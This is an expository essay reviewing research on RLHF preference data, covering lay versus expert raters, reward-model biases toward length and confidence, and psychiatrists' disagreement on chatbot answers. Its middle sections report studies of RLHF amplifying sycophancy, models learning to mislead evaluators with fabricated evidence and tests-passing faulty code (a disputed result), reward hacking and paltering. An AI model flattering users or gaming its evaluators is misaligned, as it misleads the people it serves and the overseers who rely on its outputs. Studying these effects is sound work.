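Their impossibility proof assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume instead that people choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Suppose a person with the strongest possible preference picks the favored answer 99.3% of the time, and each person judges one pair. Even then, for any training method, there is some population in which the best possible model would bring users about 2.5 times the average benefit that the method achieves. Standard RLHF and DPO can do worse. These are worst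 cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how close real populations come to them.

### One score for two groups

Even with the right weights, a single reward model cannot reproduce the judgments of two groups that disagree, because it has only one reward gap for each pair of responses. In the ibuprofen example, the lay raters' choices imply a gap of +0.41 and the experts' imply −2.94, so the model must misrepresent at least one group.

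Chakraborty and colleagues extend this observation to whole models in what they call an impossibility result. They assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, that those features have limited size, and that the reward model has learned from unlimited data. The weights learned from everyone then differ from the weights that would fit one group by at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the data, D is the limit on the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With only two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities, which is 0.55 in the example. If experts supply 10% of the judgments, the minimum error is nine times as large for them as for the lay raters.

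A further theorem applies this to the language model trained on the reward. That model must serve a group less well, by the group's own standards, than a model trained for that group alone, and the minimum shortfall grows as the group becomes more distinctive or less common in the data. The result requires ε to be positive, so it may not cover a minority group whose views lie between those of the others. "Impossible" here means that no model can serve every group ideally, though a compromise may still be acceptable to all of them.

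Chakraborty and colleagues then measured the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time. When that group was outnumbered two to one, this fell to 48.8%, slightly worse than a coin toss, and at ten to one it was 42%. Accuracy for the majority stayed between about 67% and 73%. Most of the minority's loss had therefore occurred while it still made up a third of users. Real groups that agree on many prompts would probably lose less than these simulated ones. The researchers propose training for whichever group the model serves worst, but Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this needs a minority share of roughly 20% to work well.

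### How optimization enlarges the gap

Even a reward gap of +0.18 can considerably change how often the model gives each answer. Under a drift penalty of strength β, the ideal model gives each answer its original probability times exp(r/β), up to a common factor. Training therefore multiplies the original odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. The table assumes that the original model was equally likely to write either answer.

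| Experts' weight in the data | Pooled choices for the wrong answer | Score gap | Trained model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 | 98.3% |
| 10% | 54.5% | +0.18 | 85.9% |
| 18.2% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 43.5% | −0.26 | 6.8% |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 | 0.07% |

Raising the experts' weight from 10% to 30% changes the raters' choices by 11 percentage points and the model's behavior by 79. Optimization exaggerates the lead of whichever side is ahead, so a modest correction to the data can greatly change the model's behavior if it puts the other side ahead.

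Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the effect occurs even when the reward model reproduces raters' preferences perfectly. For a pair of answers, the trained model matches the split among raters only if β is 1 and the original odds are even. On a question of taste, then, including dissenters at their true share does not ensure that their preferred answer appears at that rate. A public that splits 54.5 to 45.5 over the comic sketch would get the more popular version 85.9% of the time.

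The model's original odds of giving each answer also matter. If it initially gave the wrong answer about ibuprofen 10% of the time, training on lay raters alone would raise that to about 86%, not 98%. In tests with two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues found that one of two sampled answers was often far more likely than the other to begin with. In such cases, a reward gap may do little to change which answer the model usually gives.

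The direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages, because all these figures describe an ideal end point of training. In practice, developers may stop training early, and the learned scores may be too large or too small. Xiao and colleagues point out that β can partly correct badly scaled scores, which would make the distortion milder.

### When raters reward agreement

Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user can grow in the same way. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user appears to believe, even when it is false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace this tendency from raters' choices to the trained model. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief, such as a message from someone who is sure that ibuprofen is safe to take with their other medication, and divide the possible answers into those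 that agree with the user and those that correct them.

The paper measures rater bias using pairs of answers in which one agrees and the other does not. It averages the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, weighting each pair by how often the original model would write those answers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward exactly when this measure is positive.

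A few pairs in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose four pairs are equally common, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in three of them and 5% of the time in the fourth. The log-odds of preferring agreement are +0.41 in each of the three pairs and −2.94 in the fourth. They average −0.43, so the reward favors correction.

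Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimization makes the model agree more often if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under heavy optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse this effect. The size of the change also depends on the original model. If that model almost always corrects the user, training has few agreeing answers to amplify.

The researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and generated 64 answers agreeing with it and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports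 the theory's prediction of when sycophancy rises or falls, although the theorems assume unlimited data and exact optimization.

Missing experts could contribute to this bias, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the risk is greatest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as crowdworkers did in Anthropic's early project. They also note that raters may choose an agreeable answer because it feels supportive, even when they know it is wrong. Adding knowledgeable raters would help less in those cases.

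### From one prompt to the next

A reward model applies raters' preferences to new questions by scoring features that recur across prompts. Suppose it adds one weight if an answer sounds confident and another if it is correct. Lay raters who cannot check the facts pick the confident answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The model fits their choices best with a weight of 0.41 on confidence and zero on correctness. When asked about a drug that was not in the training data, it will then score a confident wrong answer 0.41 higher than a hesitant right one.

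If experts who pick the correct answer 95% of the time, whatever its tone, supply 10% of the data, the weight on confidence falls to 0.37 and the weight on correctness rises to 0.19. If they supply 50%, the weights are 0.25 and 0.98. Expert judgments on some questions can therefore improve scores on others, provided that the reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Without experts, the raters' choices provide no training signal for rewarding correctness.

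*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that learned to exploit surface features because those features predicted the chosen answer in the training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from the same collection, which includes HelpSteer2. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one used a list or similar structure, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

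Bharadwaj and colleagues then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, length or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They compared the scores of a reward model trained on the collection with the choices of new human raters. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and the reward model's preferences was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human preferences. So the reward model relied on these cues where people did not. Part of the problem is how the model generalizes, which a better rater pool might not fix.

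The evidence suggests that reward models penalize doubt more than they reward emphatic certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters in its data also avoided hedged answers but did not favor emphatic ones. However, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that when otherwise identical answers carried explicit confidence scores, reward models gave higher rewards to those with higher confidence scores, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

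Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five scored a direct wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong one. When the hedge came before the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The experiment does not show whether lay raters caused this bias, but the bias disadvantages any expert whose correct answer includes a warranted doubt.

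## What happens when raters cannot tell which answer is right?

The ibuprofen calculations used an invented figure, that lay raters pick the friendly wrong answer 60% of the time. But experiments show that real raters who cannot check an answer do make such mistakes, and that many of these mistakes are in the same direction.

### What raters judge instead

A rater comparing two answers about a drug interaction has to pick one even if she knows nothing about the drug. She can still tell which answer is smoother, more confident, more detailed or easier to scan. In a person's writing, these qualities are reasonable signs that the writer knows the subject. They are much weaker evidence that a language model's answer is true, because a model can write fluently and confidently about anything.

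Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who have no settled opinion construct one from cues in the context. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences by asking participants to compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapping some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Someone who had chosen a text because it got a fact right would probably have noticed more often.

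Machine translation researchers had this problem before chatbots were common. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which compares that history with work on large language models, reports that crowdworkers agreed poorly with experts, less well than automatic metrics did. It also warns that raters who give only a single score or ranking tend to favor fluency over factual accuracy.

Length is the best-studied cue. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI answers with the answers they rated highly. After adjustment for the prompt, the model and the answer's position, length had the strongest association with ratings, though the survey of priorities had not asked about it. The effect on any one choice was small. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, a formula based on length, relevance and other features predicted the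 winner 54.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. But a reward model trains on many thousands of choices, enough to learn a weak but recurring preference. Raters and reward models also favor lists, bold text, links and emojis, according to research summarized in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026).

Developers can't simply remove the reward for length, because people sometimes need a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes corrections that weakened the link between length and reward but made reward models worse at predicting raters' choices. On prompts where raters favored the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Fein and colleagues found that attempts to remove the bias could also reverse it, so reward models scored concise wrong answers higher than correct ones.

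### How far a web search goes

Raters who don't know the right answer can do badly even when they look things up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes GPQA, a science test that Rein and colleagues published in 2024, in which domain experts wrote 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% without the questions that the experts later recognized as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field spent more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted access to the web and got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

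The experts wrote these questions to be hard to answer with a web search, so the gap is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for everyday prompts. Whether a larger pool of non-experts would help depends on how their errors are spread. If 34% of them choose the right answer to a question and the rest divide evenly among the three wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 22% and the right answer still wins a vote. But if one wrong answer is tempting enough that 40% choose it, that answer wins instead.

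GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out, and later models have scored much higher. On questions like these, a model may now answer more accurately than the person rating it could.

### How confidence hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters catch. They recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific, a site for finding research participants. One group rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5 by their own criteria, and another checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice.

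Quality scores fell most when an answer refused a reasonable request, and much less when it contained factual errors. Raters also struggled to judge accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt, which made the answer irrelevant but no less accurate. Raters still reported more factual errors in these answers, and the researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the fact-checking.

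In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. They then checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
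| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three styles, researchers found the most errors in authoritative answers, while raters found the fewest there. The researchers found about 11 faulty authoritative answers for every one that raters reported, compared with fewer than two for cautious answers. Cautious answers may have contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

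Raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but little incentive to spend long on this, because they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, raters had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers.

The experts in this comparison were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing. They checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the apparent rise in true errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance. The gap between the raters' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much harder to explain by chance.

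Answers that sounded more assertive got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more assertive to people, so the correlation does not show that tone raised the scores. But a reward model trained on these scores would learn to reward assertiveness either way.

### What a model learns from approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on the approval of people who can't fully check its work. They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

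For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a pilot study had found that people usually judged a program by trying two or three simple tests. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

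They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes and the students had ten.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
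|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF barely raised the share of correct answers in any of the three setups. After RLHF, evaluators in the first setup were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two verdicts, which is worse than chance. They had not put in less effort. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

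The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of which it had made up. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators lacked time rather than qualifications. They had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and few people can read that fast. A specialist working at that speed may miss the same errors.

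However, Wen and colleagues' evidence that RLHF caused the change is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In their view, the bugs made the setup unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving at the task. When they corrected one of the three setups, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

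If a faulty setup prevents a model from learning to be right, it can only raise its reward by becoming more persuasive. The changes in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Before RLHF, capable people with little time approved between 30% and 47% of wrong answers, and that dispute doesn't affect these figures.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in other tasks by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers got a perfect rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, the training also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

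A developer watching the reward score rise would not notice such a problem. When Wu corrupted half of the preference labels, picking the answer with the highest reward worked no better than picking one at random, even though the scores kept rising.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

None of these experiments compares the labels that lay raters and domain experts give to ordinary preference data. MultiPref, a dataset that Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, lets researchers do this. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each comparison, and the dataset keeps their individual ratings.

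Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used it to measure how much the choice of pool matters. Each pool had only two raters, so they often split, and the pool's label then depended on how the researcher resolved the split. To avoid this, the main analysis covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The pools gave different labels to 23.6% of these, counting "tie" as a label, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

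Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, because comparisons on which the raters within each pool agree are probably easier than the rest. On the full dataset, the reversal rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for ties. MultiPref has no answer key, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean the crowd was wrong. The two pools may have different tastes, or the experts may be wrong.

Despite the reversals, both pools ranked the six models in the same order. Jha also examined MT-Bench, a dataset in which the benchmark's creators and recruited experts judged the same answers. On 246 comparisons where each group agreed internally, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time but again ranked the models in the same order.

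The ranking stayed stable partly by luck. Changing pools shifted each model's win rate, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and the difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two models swap places when the shifts favor the lower-ranked one by more than the gap between them, so one pair only 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one of the six models changed places 28% of the time.

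More models in the same range would be closer together. Jha estimates that changing pools would reorder a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86, and would almost certainly reorder a ranking of twenty. The estimate assumes that models are evenly spaced and that their win rates shift independently. Jha expects real leaderboards to be even less stable, because their models cluster more tightly.

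### Why averages conceal the effect on training

Even when the crowd and the experts rank models the same way, their disagreements on individual comparisons can affect a reward model. Suppose models X and Y meet in 1,000 comparisons, and the crowd reverses the experts' choice in 92 of them. If 46 reversals favor X and 46 favor Y, both groups give X the same win rate. But a reward model trained on the crowd's choices learns from the individual comparisons, including all 92 reversals.

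Now suppose the crowd chose the more confident answer in every one of those 92 cases. X wrote the more confident answer in half of them and Y in the other half, so the reversals cancel in the ranking. But every reversal still increases the reward that the reward model gives for confidence.

Random reversals would do less damage, though they would still narrow the gap between the answers' reward scores. If experts prefer one answer 80% of the time and 9.2% of judgments flip at random, the recorded preference falls to 74.5%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.07, but the same answer still scores higher.

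Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between pools because they learn from labels on individual items, but did not train any to test this. The reversal rate alone also can't show how many reversals share a pattern, which determines whether they bias the reward or only weaken it.

### Whom LLM judges agree with

Jha tested LLM judges, which developers often validate by reporting how often the judges agree with people. Three open-weight models, two from Qwen and one from Google, each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with the answers shown in both orders. When a judge's verdict was the same in both orders, all three models agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts.

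| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Lean toward the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

The lean is modest and depends on the analysis. When Jha counted all comparisons, the lean fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero. A first run of the second judge, on half as many comparisons, had also been inconclusive. The order of the answers mattered far more, since swapping it reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

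Jha first suspected that noise in the judges' verdicts affected the comparison, but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judge leaned toward the crowd least. Another possible explanation is that the judges were trained on preference data from crowdworkers, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data their developers had used.

If that is the reason, an LLM judge that replaces crowdworkers may keep some of their habits. Judges can also add biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges favored vague and flattering answers more than human raters did. Nearly all of the fifteen judges that Wu tested gave in to explicit social pressure.

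### Questions a program can check

Raters' impressions matter less when a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution, verifying each step of a formal proof or running code. A confident tone doesn't affect these checks, and developers now train models directly on the results. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often can't capture more complex human preferences.

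Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval. Accuracy improved, and when these models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

Their main programming experiment used a weaker check. The reward also came from a program, but it ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, so it could reward code that failed in ways those tests didn't cover. In one example, the trained model's code passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's code passed 58.3%.

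Many of these checks also rely on work that experts have done. GPQA can be graded automatically because scientists wrote its answer key. A program could check whether an answer about ibuprofen mentions the interaction with blood-pressure drugs, but only if someone who knew about the interaction had put it on the program's list. It would be harder for a program to catch the omission the nurse objected to, where the model didn't first ask the baby's age when answering a question about a fever, unless someone had anticipated it. The comic sketch about the shopkeeper has no correct result to check.

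### Raters and judges with tools

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers can help raters check them. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI built a dataset of 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million after review. People verified a small part, and language models used similar verified examples to label much of the rest. Raters had to use a search engine for factual questions and a language model to run code. They could also consult other AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves.

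In one experiment, the same raters reviewed three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. Without the new data, the team's reward model averaged 71.0 points across several benchmarks. It averaged 71.4 with the data raters produced when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 72.1 when they also had guidelines that a language model drafted for each comparison. When raters could also use the tools and followed the full checking procedure, the average was 74.2.

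Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may be noise. The last gain is too large to be noise, and it came from raters who were no more expert than before. In a separate test, filtering comparisons with LLM judges alone added only 0.1 points. Giving the judges similar examples that people had verified added another 0.9 points.

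Tools work best when raters can look up the missing fact or run a program to check the answer. A rater can look up the ibuprofen interaction, for example, if they think to do so. Web access hardly helped the non-experts who took GPQA, because they needed to understand the science well enough to use what they found.

LLM judges have been similarly uneven. Liu and colleagues report that on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting chose the correct answer in 100% of the coding pairs, 87.5% of the mathematics pairs and only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. Newer judges are likely to do better. A judge can often work through a calculation or trace a program step by step, but it can't work out a fact it never learned by reasoning alone.

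### Models that outdo their supervisors

A model may also know more than its raters and be able to learn what they want without copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of a human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The share of the gap that the strong model recovers is

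(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 70% of the time when trained on weak labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the strong model trained on weak labels has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. When training also reinforced its own confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% with supervisors close to the student in ability.

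In the experiment closest to this subject, strong models learned to predict the human choices that OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Even full recovery would not have shown that a model can correct for raters' errors, because the experiment counted the raters' own choices as correct.

A strong model is most likely to outdo its supervisors when it can already answer correctly and their mistakes follow no simple pattern. Burns and colleagues warn that it may imitate systematic errors if they are easy to learn. A habit of choosing the more confident answer could produce such errors, because it is a very simple pattern. In their experiments, larger models copied fewer of the mistakes made by the weak model supervising them, but human mistakes may be easier to copy because language models learn so much about human behavior from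 their training text.

This approach might therefore work for the ibuprofen question if lay raters' errors were scattered, since a capable model's training data probably covers the interaction. It is less promising if those raters consistently reward a friendly yes. The comic sketch has no hidden right answer for the model to recover, so the model would still need to learn what the shopkeeper's son thinks.

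In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on 30% of the human labels in a preference dataset. They then had it label the remaining comparisons and gave the most weight to those it labeled with the most certainty. Larger models trained on these labels outperformed models trained on the human labels.

One plausible reason is that the small model learned what raters' choices had in common but not their individual mistakes. It would also have learned any preference for confident answers that most raters share, and that preference could be among the patterns it was most certain of. The researchers measured success with another reward model, not with experts or an answer key, so part of the improvement they found could be a stronger version of the same bias.

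## Does hiring experts settle what is correct?

A developer who replaces lay raters with domain experts still has to decide what to do when the experts disagree. In MultiPref, the two experts who judged each comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some expert disagreements come from mistakes or differences in taste, and others from different ideas of good practice within the same profession.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

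Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how much psychiatrists agree on the quality of chatbot answers to people in distress. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, on problems ranging from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts, and collected answers from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists practiced for 90 minutes with a shared rubric (a written scoring guide). Each then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written them.

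The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

Here V_answers is the variance between answers, V_raters is the variance from some raters giving higher scores overall than others, and V_rest is the remaining variance, including variance from one rater's reaction to one answer. An ICC of 1 means that scores depend only on the answer, and researchers conventionally call values below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clear the answer was about the model's limits) to 0.295 for active listening.

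Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores divides V_raters and V_rest by three, which raises the ICC for boundaries only to 0.223. By the same calculation, a developer would need to average scores from 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the conventional threshold for excellent reliability. Those scores would precisely measure the average of the psychiatrists' different standards.

Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's α, which compares the raters' disagreement with what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance. For boundaries it was −0.203. A steady difference in strictness can make α negative even if the psychiatrists did not rank the answers in opposite orders. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2, they disagree every time, while two scores drawn at random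 from the whole set would match about half the time, so α is close to −1.

Psychiatrist C gave 92% of the answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. Their average scores differed by 1.69 points on boundaries and 1.24 points on empathy.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Their scores for these answers deviated by about 0.60 points on average, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. These differences are modest, but seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm.

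### Three ideas of a good answer

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and did not mark it down for missing a chance to engage more deeply. Psychiatrist B wanted answers that would lead people to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by making someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and personal circumstances. Because the model has no access to these, C wanted its answers to state explicitly that they came from an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if an answer was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

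Training a model on the average of the psychiatrists' scores can teach it a standard that none of them applied. In the rubric, a 4 for boundaries means that the answer states the model's role clearly, and a 2 means that it has no disclaimer. If A gives an answer a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which is the score for an answer that has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive.

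Clinical teams compromise too, but their members usually know what they have agreed to. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging is a policy choice that affects some users more than others. Strict boundaries may drive away people who have no other support, and loose ones may leave people confused about what the chatbot is.

Some of the disagreement about harm may come from a misunderstanding of the rating scale rather than a difference in clinical philosophy. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest average scores for its severity and likelihood, 4.73 and 4.78. But in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently rated the answers as the safest, unless C read the scale the other way round.

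### How far the result reaches

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof because it shows that such disagreement can happen, not how common it is. They had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so they could not separate a school of thought from one person's habits. All three psychiatrists had trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would be over time.

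A low ICC can also reflect the choice of answers. If four capable models write answers of similar quality, V_answers is small, and even modest disagreement between raters outweighs it. If V_answers is 0.2 and the other two variances add up to 0.5, the ICC is 0.29. If the developer added enough bad answers to raise V_answers to 1.0, the ICC would rise to 0.67 with the same raters.

Differences in strictness also matter less in preference data than in scores, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. The psychiatrists rated answers instead of choosing between pairs, so their ratings don't directly show how often they would have preferred different answers.

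Psychiatry is also an especially hard case. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 on the kappa scale, depending on the diagnosis. The psychiatrists in their study had even less information, because they saw one invented message and one reply, with no medical history. B described having to imagine the person receiving the answer, and noted that a colleague might imagine someone else.

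Clinicians in the same field agreed much more in a study with a different design. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each, and reached an α of 0.77. They used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it needed to. The three clinicians still split two to one on about 25% of ratings. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another "High Potential for Harm".

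All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and received training and feedback, which probably helped them agree. The rubric also settled a question that had divided A and C by having clinicians mark a chatbot's failure to mention that it is an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". They only had to check whether the chatbot mentioned it, regardless of how important they thought that was. High agreement in applying a rubric therefore doesn't show that experts would have chosen the same rubric.

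### When a second look settles the matter

In mathematics, experts can usually resolve a disagreement by checking the work again. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges marked more than 5,000 proofs by language models as correct or incorrect. All the judges had experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad or the late stages of national selection for it. About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

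If judges err independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². An agreement rate of 0.904 then implies an error rate of about 5% per judge. Both judges would be wrong about the same proof only once in 400 cases, so a second judge is a good safeguard against slips.

Mathematicians agree less when they have to award partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts score 48 flawed solutions from 0 to 7 with a marking scheme. The experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Whether a proof has a gap is a mathematical question, but graders rely partly on convention to decide how many points to deduct for it.

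### What physicians decide when they write a rubric

Medical evaluations increasingly use similar marking schemes. OpenAI released one, HealthBench, in 2025 with the help of 262 physicians. Each criterion describes something a good or bad answer would do. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, and that a grader marks it as met or not met. For the question about a baby's fever, a pediatrician might award eight points for asking the baby's age and deduct nine for recommending aspirin. Graders who would not have thought to ask about age can then check whether the answer does.

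The writers of a rubric also decide what doesn't count. If nobody writes a criterion about cultural context, an answer loses no points for ignoring it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a rubric made by 14 clinicians in China, of whom two set the scope, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence and two ruled on disputes. Such rulings can exclude a minority school of thought, and people who use the finished rubric may never learn that there was a dispute.

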